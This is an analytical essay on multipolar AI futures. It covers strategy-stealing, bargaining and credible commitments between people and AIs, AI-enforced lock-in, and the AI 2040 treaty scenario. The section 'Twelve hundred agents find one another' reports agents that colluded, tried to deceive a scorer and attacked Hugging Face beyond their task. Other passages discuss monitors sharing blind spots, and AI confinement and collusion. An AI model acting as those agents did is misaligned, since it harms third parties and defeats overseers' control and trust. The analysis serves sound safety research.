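People might avoid the fate of Poland if some of the powerful AIs worked for them. Paul Christiano examined this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose that an AI whose goals nobody shares controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and that people control the other 99 per cent and have aligned AI that is just as capable. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the hostile AI. Whatever it does to gain influence, each group can have its own AI do something equivalent. By symmetry all 100 players should do equally well, so people should keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-term future. (Christiano credited this argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor.)

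The groups only have to acquire savings, knowledge and security as effectively as the hostile AI does. They don't have to copy its goals, or even know what they eventually want, because they can decide later how to use what they acquire.

Christiano went on to consider how the assumption might fail, and its conditions are demanding. Aligned AI must be as capable as unaligned AI. If making a system safe also makes it slower, people who copy an unaligned AI's strategy will still fall behind. People must also be willing to copy that strategy, and a group that obeys the law, reviews what its AI does and spends money on living well is following a different one. Finally, a hostile AI that cannot outwit a group's AI may be able to persuade the group to give its own AI bad instructions.

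The symmetry also fails when both sides can lose. An AI doesn't breathe or catch diseases, so it can threaten to release a pathogen, while people have no equivalent threat. People would rationally give up much more than 1 per cent of what they own to prevent the release.

If these conditions hold, strategy-stealing is the best available reason to think that a peace among AIs would also protect people. But it would protect only people who have capable AI and resources for it to manage. A balance of power also cannot replace alignment, because people are part of the balance only if some of the AIs are really aligned with them.

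### A promise from the side that is getting stronger

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war between people and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 per cent. Any settlement that gives each side more than 40 per cent would be better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states still fight. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

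His reasoning is easy to follow with invented numbers. Count everything at stake as 1. People would have a 0.6 chance of winning a conflict with AIs today, and fighting would cost them 0.1, so fighting now is worth

0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

Later, their chance of winning will have dropped to 0.3, and fighting will be worth only 0.2. From then on the AIs need concede at most 0.2 to keep them from fighting. If the later period makes up 90 per cent of what is at stake, peace is worth at most

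0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

to people, even if the AIs let them have absolutely everything in the meantime. So people do better to attack now.

The AIs get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from the war, and the fighting destroys 0.2, so any settlement that gave people between 0.5 and 0.7 would be better for both sides. But the AIs would have to promise people at least 0.44 of the later period, more than twice what they would need to concede once that period began. Unless something binds the AIs to that promise, people have no reason to believe it.

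Salib and Goldstein, who recognise this problem, are only partly right that trade avoids it by making both sides richer. War does more harm if it also ends future trade, so suppose the harm to each side rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Fighting now is then worth 0.3 to people, but fighting later is worth nothing to them. The AIs therefore need concede nothing later, and peace is worth only the 0.1 that people can have at the start. With these numbers, the harm to each side would have to reach half of everything at stake before people preferred peace without a binding promise.

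Reducing the shift in power works better. If people kept a 0.54 chance of winning in the later period, the AIs would have to keep conceding 0.44, and no promise would be necessary. The spare capacity discussed earlier would also help, because it lets people do without AI with bearable losses.

AIs might in some ways be better than states at making binding promises. A system could let others inspect its code, or accept changes that made breaking its word impossible. But others can rely on such a promise only as far as they can check it. People can't check it by reading billions of numerical parameters, though another AI might be able to. AIs may therefore be better at making binding promises to one another than to people, and a group of AIs that can bind its members will bargain as one party against people who can't check what the members have agreed. A promise to people would also have to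 cover every copy and successor of the system that made it, as well as rivals that never promised anything.

People have trouble binding themselves too, because a parliament can repeal any rights it grants. Salib and Goldstein address the worry that rights for AIs might create a point of no return. They reply that after a frightening incident people would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights would not stop them. This reassures people but weakens the argument for the rights. If people can cancel the rights in a crisis, AIs have less reason to rely on them then, which is when the rights have to prevent an attack. Rights that people couldn't cancel would make the peace more secure, but people would then have to seize lawful property to take power back, and every AI that owned property would have a reason to resist.

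### Twelve hundred agents find one another

By the summer of 2026 there was evidence of how a large group of capable agents behaves when nobody is directing it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to break into one particular program through one particular flaw, without contacting the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

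Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in their shared infrastructure. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it and to fail them, so they did not simply submit it. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. They attacked the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined.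 Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers".

The agents created a great deal of social order in less than a week, and this matters most for a multipolar world. They assigned owners to shared resources and let one another veto risky steps, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. They exchanged favours, and one offered to guard another's files in return for the same protection. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Agents with little chance of passing took risks with their own tasks to get information for the rest, sometimes under pressure from others acting as recruiters. The hopeful accounts rely on ownership, reciprocity and verifiable promises to keep AIs peaceful,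 but here these made the agents better at working against the people who had set the test.

A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to trick people, although it had found the stolen credentials that made the attack possible, as readers noted in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. Their restraint does not seem to have alerted anyone at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible.

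The incident is weaker evidence about rival AIs than the numbers make it appear. The agents had the same kind of task and the same idea of success, and they had been told to hack as part of the test. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to a model called GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to a single internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The agents were close to being copies of one another, and they met almost none of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion. The investigators also could not question the main model and studied only about a week of activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

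Still, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and believed it had succeeded, so a company's assurance that its systems cannot communicate is now weak evidence.

### AI police

Controlled experiments suggest that AIs do not cooperate in every setting. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models from three companies play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against classic strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. More successful players made up a larger share of the next round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when surrounded by hostile ones, and did very badly there. Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. The models' written reasoning often mentioned how long the game was likely to last, which also determines whether players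 trade or attack in Salib and Goldstein's game.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) came closer to testing whether AIs would police one another. Models could pay into a common fund, and could choose to join a group whose members could punish those who didn't contribute. Some ordinary language models kept contributions high, but models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often kept their money and let others pay. Both experiments used small artificial games and models that are now far out of date. Together with the July incident, though, they suggest that incentives matter a great deal, since agents with private rewards let the group down while agents that thought they shared a goal made sacrifices for it.

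A company that wants AIs to report one another should therefore avoid giving the monitors the same goal as the agents they watch. It should also not rely on the number of monitors alone. If each monitor misses one serious violation in five, and their mistakes are independent, three monitors will all miss a violation only 0.8 per cent of the time, and five only 0.03 per cent. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that all the monitors share a blind spot or side with the agent they are watching, three monitors will miss 5.8 per cent of violations, five will miss 5.03 per cent, and even a thousand will miss 5 per cent. Once there are a few monitors, making them different from one another is far more useful than adding more.

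AI agents that check one another could realistically share a blind spot. Wijk and colleagues had so much material from July that they had to leave most of the reading to AI, at a cost of about $400,000. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack on a small scale. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's files under a harmless description. The AI that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI, which reviewed the write-up, judged that it might have *overstated* the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that either AI was understating the matter on purpose. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, in what looked like small tests.

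People did catch the reviewers' mistake, without having to read all 70,000 messages. Checking an accusation is much easier than discovering the offence, so people may be able to judge between AIs that are far better at finding evidence, if some AI has a reason to accuse and can point to something a person can read. The July messages were in abbreviated but mostly readable English. But if two superintelligent systems disagree about whether a trade agreement will leave people without land in thirty years, they may have no evidence that a human judge could follow.

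## Using AI to hold institutions fixed for very long periods

A balance among rival AIs lasts only until one of them pulls far enough ahead. If one side wins, or the leading powers agree to act together, they may want to keep an institution in force permanently, such as a constitution, a ban on a weapon or the rule of one family. Every attempt to do this so far has either failed eventually or begun fairly recently. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could make it possible to preserve such institutions for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, though it need not be superintelligent. They say little about how likely anyone is to use AI this way.

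### Why regimes have changed

Rulers die, and their successors want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Values also shift as technology changes. Farming, for example, brought people into larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. Soldiers and officials stage coups, or stand aside while others do. Foreign enemies also defeat regimes in war, which is how Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. Better living conditions abroad can also unsettle a regime, as Caplan believes happened when Soviet party members saw how much richer and happier people were elsewhere.

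AI could weaken each of these causes. Software doesn't age. If AI runs the army and the police, no general can defect. A world government has no foreign enemies and no richer neighbours. New inventions would still disrupt institutions until there was little left to invent, but a government with an overwhelming lead and any number of loyal AI workers is unlikely to lose to a small group whose values happen to suit the latest technology.

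Removing only one cause of institutional change, such as aging, would achieve little, because a dictator who never aged could still be overthrown by his generals. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

### Copying a rule exactly

A scribe's mistakes pile up over the centuries, but a computer can repair a digital record. Suppose that each of three copies has a 0.001 chance of going bad in a given year, independently of the others. At the end of the year a computer compares them and overwrites any odd one out with the version that the other two share. This fails only if at least two copies go bad in the same year, which has a probability of

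3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

| Copies | Chance of failure in a year | Chance of failure within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | practically certain |
| 3 | 0.000003 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.00000001 | 1% |
| 7 | 0.000000000035 | 0.0035% |

Without the yearly comparison and repair, each copy would have an even chance of being bad after about 693 years, and a majority vote would then be no more reliable than a single copy.

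The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is a further 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a single event alters all of them, such as a faulty update, an insider with the passwords or a bug in the program that compares them. The yearly risk stays above 1 in 10,000 however many copies there are, and the record has practically no chance of lasting a million years. To keep the risk from shared causes at 1 per cent over that time, its owners would have to reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 100 million. Keeping copies on different continents protects them from earthquakes, but not from a faulty update installed at every site.

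### Who says what the rule means?

Copying a text exactly preserves its words but doesn't settle what they mean. The American constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, when flogging was a common penalty, but judges have changed their minds about which punishments those words forbid.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing a mind along with the text, such as a digital copy of a founder's brain or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

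Storing the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, would let the institution ask it the same question in a thousand years and get the same answer. But people would have new questions by then. Suppose a constitution guarantees one vote per person, and five centuries later a citizen who exists as software makes a million copies of herself and asks for a million votes. The institution's original AI judge was trained before such cases existed, so somebody has to brief it. The ruling may depend on whether the briefing begins with how the copies live and what they feel or with what they would do to the next election, even though the judge's weights are unchanged.

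Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this problem. The institution could load many copies of the judge, brief them in different orders, let them argue, and treat lasting disagreement as a warning. If an argument kept causing trouble, a cautious institution could prevent its AIs from encountering it. It could also halt progress in philosophy, or even stop all technological and social change so that no new dilemmas arose. That would probably work, but people would be living in a society that banned new questions to protect the views it already held.

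### Enforcement, defence and a million years

The AIs that enforce the rules have to stay loyal as they learn, but learning may change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting them often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and testing them all in simulated crises. They think a dominant institution would have an easier alignment problem than today's companies do, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and the institution could forbid competing AI, which would allow it to use slow and expensive safety methods.

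Supervisors that are copies of the AIs they supervise will tend to share their faults, as the near-identical agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and adding more copies won't fix that. Resetting the AIs would at least erase any memory of earlier dealings, which is one of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion.

The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, having an AI watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. The annual cost would fall below $20 trillion after two decades at the slow rate, or to about $2.3 trillion after one decade at the fast rate.

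They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It would have little reason to censor anyone, because nothing people said could threaten it. People could publish, march and strike freely, but this wouldn't change anything.

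If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and equipped it to defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society that accepted complete stagnation could last that long. The main threats they can't rule out are alien civilisations, usable resources eventually running out, and unknown physics. Natural disasters would be a smaller threat to machines than to people. An estimate they cite puts the natural risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 63 per cent over a million years. Machines whose power didn't depend on sunlight could survive the years of darkness that an asteroid or a supervolcano would cause.

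The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations don't die of old age either, yet their values change a great deal. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". He also doubts that an AI's values would be separate from the parts of it that change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues partly agree. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and they admit that they can't rule out every source of drift in AI. But software rots mostly because the systems around it change, so an institution that controlled those systems could prevent this, again by allowing less to change.

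In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing argument, but nobody has tested any of it over even a decade. The million-year claim is therefore speculative, but a much shorter lock-in could still mean a permanent loss of control for the people living under it. After three centuries, nobody would remember another way of living, and even three copies of a record have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of failing over that period.

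### Early choices that could last

MacAskill asks which decisions made in the next few decades might still matter in the distant future. In the cases of lock-in that worry him most, the rulers could change course at any time but never want to. He thinks people usually picture lock-in wrongly, as a state nobody can leave.

One such decision is what the first very capable AI systems should obey. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might in practice become a world government. The project would have to choose a constitution for its AI, and the most obvious choice would give the project's board the final say.

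The values people give to the minds they design could also keep institutions fixed. Most new minds will probably be digital, and their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens who had been built to admire him. Even without a dictator, one generation could pass on its moral opinions so exactly that no later generation would question them. People might also make their own beliefs permanent, for instance to prove their loyalty to a religion or a party.

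Property rights in space might last longest. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Auctioning them would favour whoever was richest at the time.

A group can start to entrench itself before it is able to hold power forever. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of falling changes from one stage to the next. If the risk is 10 per cent in every stage, the government will eventually fall, and it has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through the first ten stages, which would take about 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

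MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how good the long-term future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

### A future that nobody chose

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) examines the opposite danger, that competition will produce a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, and his main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced. Selection among competing AIs could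 change digital minds similarly, and much faster.

Assadi sees three things that might prevent this. A world government could ban practices that help in competition but nobody wants. States could coordinate without one, much as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s, when they drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

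If nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each factor assumes that the earlier safeguards are absent. With invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, this comes to 0.15. To get it below 1 per cent with three equal factors, someone would have to be about 78 per cent confident of each safeguard, given that the others had failed.

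Others are more confident. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that several leading theories of international relations imply that humanity, if it survives, will probably come under a world system of governance. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson observes that countries already converge on many policies without a world government, because the elites who set those policies share a culture. This makes coordination look easier, but most people have had little say in what those elites believe.

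AI might help states coordinate by enforcing their treaties. MacAskill imagines two countries that align all their military and police AIs with a treaty and let each other verify the alignment. This verification could be hard. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers competed to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that looked correct to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program could make a detector accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

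A world government would avoid this problem, but Assadi warns that, without competitors, it might become a tyranny far more stable than any before it.

### Firm enough to protect people, loose enough to correct

Bostrom and colleagues recommend "conditional stabilisation", which means that somebody should be able to impose drastic measures in time if a failure of coordination would otherwise be catastrophic. These measures might include a singleton (a single decision-making body at the top of the world order) or intensive global surveillance. A body with those powers may be hard to remove once the danger has passed, because an arrangement that can prevent a catastrophe has to withstand people who want to abolish it, including those who are right to want that.

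In early 1861 the United States Congress tried to avert a civil war by approving a constitutional amendment that would have ruled out any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it, war broke out, and slavery ended in 1865. An AI that enforced such an amendment might have prevented the war, but it would also have kept millions of people and their descendants enslaved.

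The usual compromise is to make a rule hard but not impossible to repeal. In this example, which uses invented figures, a new generation votes every 25 years on whether to repeal a rule. With a simple majority, each generation has a 2 per cent chance of repealing a good rule by mistake and a 50 per cent chance of repealing a bad one. A very high threshold cuts these chances to 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent. A third procedure requires two successive generations to vote for repeal, each by a simple majority.

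| Procedure | Good rule survives 1,000 years | Bad rule survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 45% | practically never |
| Very high threshold | 99.6% | 67% |
| Two generations must agree | 98.5% | 0.02% |

Having two generations vote works far better here than setting a higher threshold, for the same reason that spare copies protect a record. Both methods depend on errors being independent. If one AI teaches both generations, or parents choose their children's values, the second vote adds very little.

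Some kinds of lock-in may still be good. International law treats a few prohibitions, including those on slavery, torture and genocide, as binding on every state without exception. Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence strengthens the case for guaranteeing people some power over their own lives. They say most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

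Waiting until everyone knows more can also make some agreements harder to reach. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) compares some early agreements to insurance, which nobody will sell for a house after lightning has struck it. Two countries that each think they have an even chance of winning the race to superintelligence may both gladly promise to share the benefits, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign.

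The best institutions to make permanent are narrow protections that help people notice and correct other mistakes, such as the right to criticise the government and the right to vote. Even with these, someone has to decide who counts as a person and so has the rights.

### Expiry dates, amendments and a ban on lock-in

MacAskill proposes in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that any major new institution of global governance should be explicitly temporary and need renewal. His model is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began in 1964 under interim agreements. In 1973, permanent agreements replaced them and gave the United States less control.

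Expiry dates have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, most of them surveillance powers, to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The federal ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004.

A world institution backed by AI would be harder to end than Intelsat, whose managers didn't control the other members' armies or newspapers. By MacAskill's own reasoning, a body that is secure for ten years can use that time to arrange its renewal. If the institution is also the only thing preventing some catastrophe, voters will renew it however badly it behaves. An expiry date is useful only if people can survive without the institution, which again requires spare capacity and a workable alternative.

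Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, could change. AI would protect the amendment procedure and leave the outcome to the voters. This is the most promising of the proposals, because people could change nearly everything without a revolution. But the AI would have to decide whether a vote had been free and whether the voters had been deceived. If it got that wrong, people couldn't resort to a revolution, because the institution would have made one impossible.

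The most modest idea is to lock in only a ban on further lock-in. MacAskill acknowledged in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that this is a paradox, since it means fixing some institutions to keep the rest open to change. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to regulate competition between values would itself be likely to cause lock-in. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition.

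A narrower ban would partly meet his objection. States could agree that no AI soldier or police officer may be loyal to a person instead of the law, and that nobody may hold high office without a fixed term. They could inspect one another without creating a world authority. They would still have to decide whether a later majority could repeal the ban. If it could, a government that wanted to entrench itself would need only to win that vote. If it couldn't, the states would have to define lock-in precisely enough to enforce the definition forever, and MacAskill concedes that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects.

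## AI 2040: a treaty, a slow approach and a handover

Plans for institutions backed by AI usually assume that somebody already has trustworthy AI and the power to use it. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, tries to describe the years before that. The group is a small forecasting organization directed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its account runs from a treaty between the United States and China to the day when AIs take over part of the work of government. Nobody has published a more detailed account of a well-governed path to superintelligence.

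Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in a launch post that *AI 2040* shows what they think should happen, not what will. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), tried to predict where the race between AI companies would lead. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and another in which it slows down.

*AI 2040* assumes that American leaders make only good choices, but it tries to predict how other governments would really behave, including cheating when that benefits them. This distinction is explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor who speaks only for himself. The scenario therefore predicts what would follow if the United States acted wisely, but gives little indication of whether it will. According to Timewell, a Japanese company that blogs about AI for executives, its authors give the plan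 a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

They call it Plan A and compare it with four others:

- **Plan S** is a halt to all progress at the frontier. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says it would last at least a few years, and might end when researchers have made enough progress on alignment or have built reliable lie detectors.
- **Plan B** is for a world in which China refuses a deal. The United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing its lead, and tries to slow China down.
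- **Plans C and D** involve less government. In a 2025 classification that used the same letters, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's authors, defined C as a world where the leading company spends its own lead on safety, and D as one where it mostly competes and a few worried employees do what they can. Timewell reports that the authors think D the likeliest, at 25 to 50 per cent.

### A treaty for governments that expect cheating

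In the scenario, the 2028 US election is largely about AI. The next president proposes joint regulation to China, and the two countries reach a deal in 2029. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster. China signs partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

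Neither government trusts the other, so each has to be able to check that the other is keeping to the treaty. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps. First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Second, they find the existing chips, most of which are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Third, they move nearly all the chips to licensed sites where inspectors from the other country can see what the chips are doing. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to develop.

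AI 2040 expects 98.5 per cent of existing chips to be found and assumes that China hides the rest in a secret military project. In an online discussion, one of its authors estimated that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and about a 10 per cent chance of secretly building AI that outperforms top experts before 2040. The same author put the chance that the treaty would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50 per cent. By these estimates, politics is a much bigger threat to the plan than hidden chips. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent.

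The odds of a treaty depend on whether China wants one. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic doubts that it would. American AI is perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind gains most from one.

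### Public research and dozens of companies

Under the treaty, companies publish everything about how they train AI: the designs, the training methods and the alignment techniques. AI 2040 calls this total research transparency. An AI company's main advantage today is knowing things its rivals don't, so it has a strong incentive to find better algorithms first. That incentive mostly disappears if everyone gets the algorithms at once. Companies that were behind can catch up, and by the 2030s dozens of them, in several countries, are working at the frontier.

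AI 2040 proposes this partly to prevent a small group from ruling everyone else. It argues that if one company aligned its AI and won the race, a handful of people would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. With dozens of companies under many governments, nobody would have that opportunity. Outsiders could also see a dangerous experiment in time to object.

An example from 2031 shows how objections would work. A Chinese company finds signs that an AI could learn on the job from small amounts of data. This would be very profitable, but it would undermine safety tests, because they examine a model before anyone uses it. American regulators are alarmed, but their Chinese counterparts are content. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and both countries ban the technique. In general, the participating countries, called the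 Consortium, forbid whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

The critic quoted above thinks this is half a treaty because it has elaborate rules for catching cheats but none for settling disagreements, which is what most treaties are for. The critic doesn't think the omission is an accident, because any procedure that suited the United States would probably not suit China. One of the authors answered that they had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and still thought that openness plus improvised bargaining was better than what exists now. That is probably true, but it means the authors can't be confident that the Consortium would decide as wisely as it does in the story.

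Publication also can't be undone. If governments later conclude that a technique was too dangerous to share, everyone will already have it.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The treaty's main defence against cheating is mutually assured compute destruction, the threat that each country can destroy the other's computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, gives the clearest explanation. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages allowing them to run. China puts its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys the offender's machines.

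The authors need this threat because their plan holds back software and lets hardware grow. Davidson uses their figures to calculate the danger. Total computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so if the treaty collapsed, the explosion would be

- 5² = 25 times faster in 2033, and
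- 5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040.

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. These numbers are very uncertain. Larsen's best guess is that ten times less computing power slows the explosion by a factor of six, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If more computing power speeds it up by the same factors, the 2040 explosion would take between two hours and two and a half days, which is too fast for any government to negotiate a response.

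Davidson calls the accumulated hardware "dry tinder", and he doubts that the threat of destruction would keep it safe. The victim would have to detect cheating within days or hours and destroy well-defended buildings before the cheater copied its AI elsewhere. He worries most that the victim might not want to go through with the attack.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Nuclear deterrence prevents attacks because each side expects the other to retaliate. With data centres, the same fear would stop a country from attacking a rival that broke the treaty, because the rival could destroy its data centres in return. An exchange of attacks would also weaken China relative to the United States. In 2040 China has slightly more than half as much computing power as the United States, but it would have a tenth as much once both had lost their active machines and turned to those in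 storage.

The threat also becomes less believable over time, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a strike always stops the cheat but costs the country that launches it a share *C* of everything it has, while doing nothing costs that country everything with probability *p*. It should strike only if *p* is greater than *C*. In 2030, when data centres are a small part of the economy, *C* might be 0.05, so a 6 per cent risk of disaster would justify a strike. But a strike must also destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat will quickly rebuild, and by the late 2030s these make up most of the physical economy. If *C* is 0.8, leaders must be over 80 per cent sure of disaster before they strike, or about 89 per cent sure if a strike works only half the time. They would have to become that confident from ambiguous evidence, because an illicit training run is much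 harder to recognise than a missile launch.

As one remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking anyone. This would make the threat more believable. But governments would then be handing AI a decision about war years before the scenario's handover, when AI 2040 doesn't yet consider AI trustworthy enough to make it.

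Davidson would rather start by limiting hardware and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments could allow more chips later if that turned out to be safer, but few would agree to destroy chips they already had. The drawback is that more efficient software may reason in ways nobody can read, whereas extra computing power lets companies run large models that reason in readable language. Larsen accepts that Davidson's alternative deserves its own scenario, and Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. Governments could sign a treaty before settling this if it limited both hardware and software in the first years, though companies would then have less reason to support it.

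### Ten years at the level of human experts

Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". *AI 2040* has reasons to avoid a much longer transition. Arms treaties tend to decay: New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011, and Russia suspended it in 2023. A hidden project would eventually succeed. Chips and algorithms also improve until someone can train a dangerous model on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

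Both countries therefore raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together. Around 2035 they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and put millions or billions of copies to work on aligning their successors. The copies may not be trustworthy, so for now safety depends on confining them. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that stealing a model through them would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch every action and report anything suspicious to people. AI 2040 accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

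Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, report that during this slowdown the American economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, under a cap of one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. The government pays every citizen a yearly dividend, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. To monitor this growth, countries confine AI-run industry to special zones that foreign inspectors can visit.

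Much of this depends on contested assumptions about how quickly AI can transform physical industry. One economic commentator who broadly supports the plan expected annual growth of 30 to 60 per cent, rather than 85 per cent. At 30 per cent, output would grow about sixfold in seven years, compared with about 74-fold at 85 per cent.

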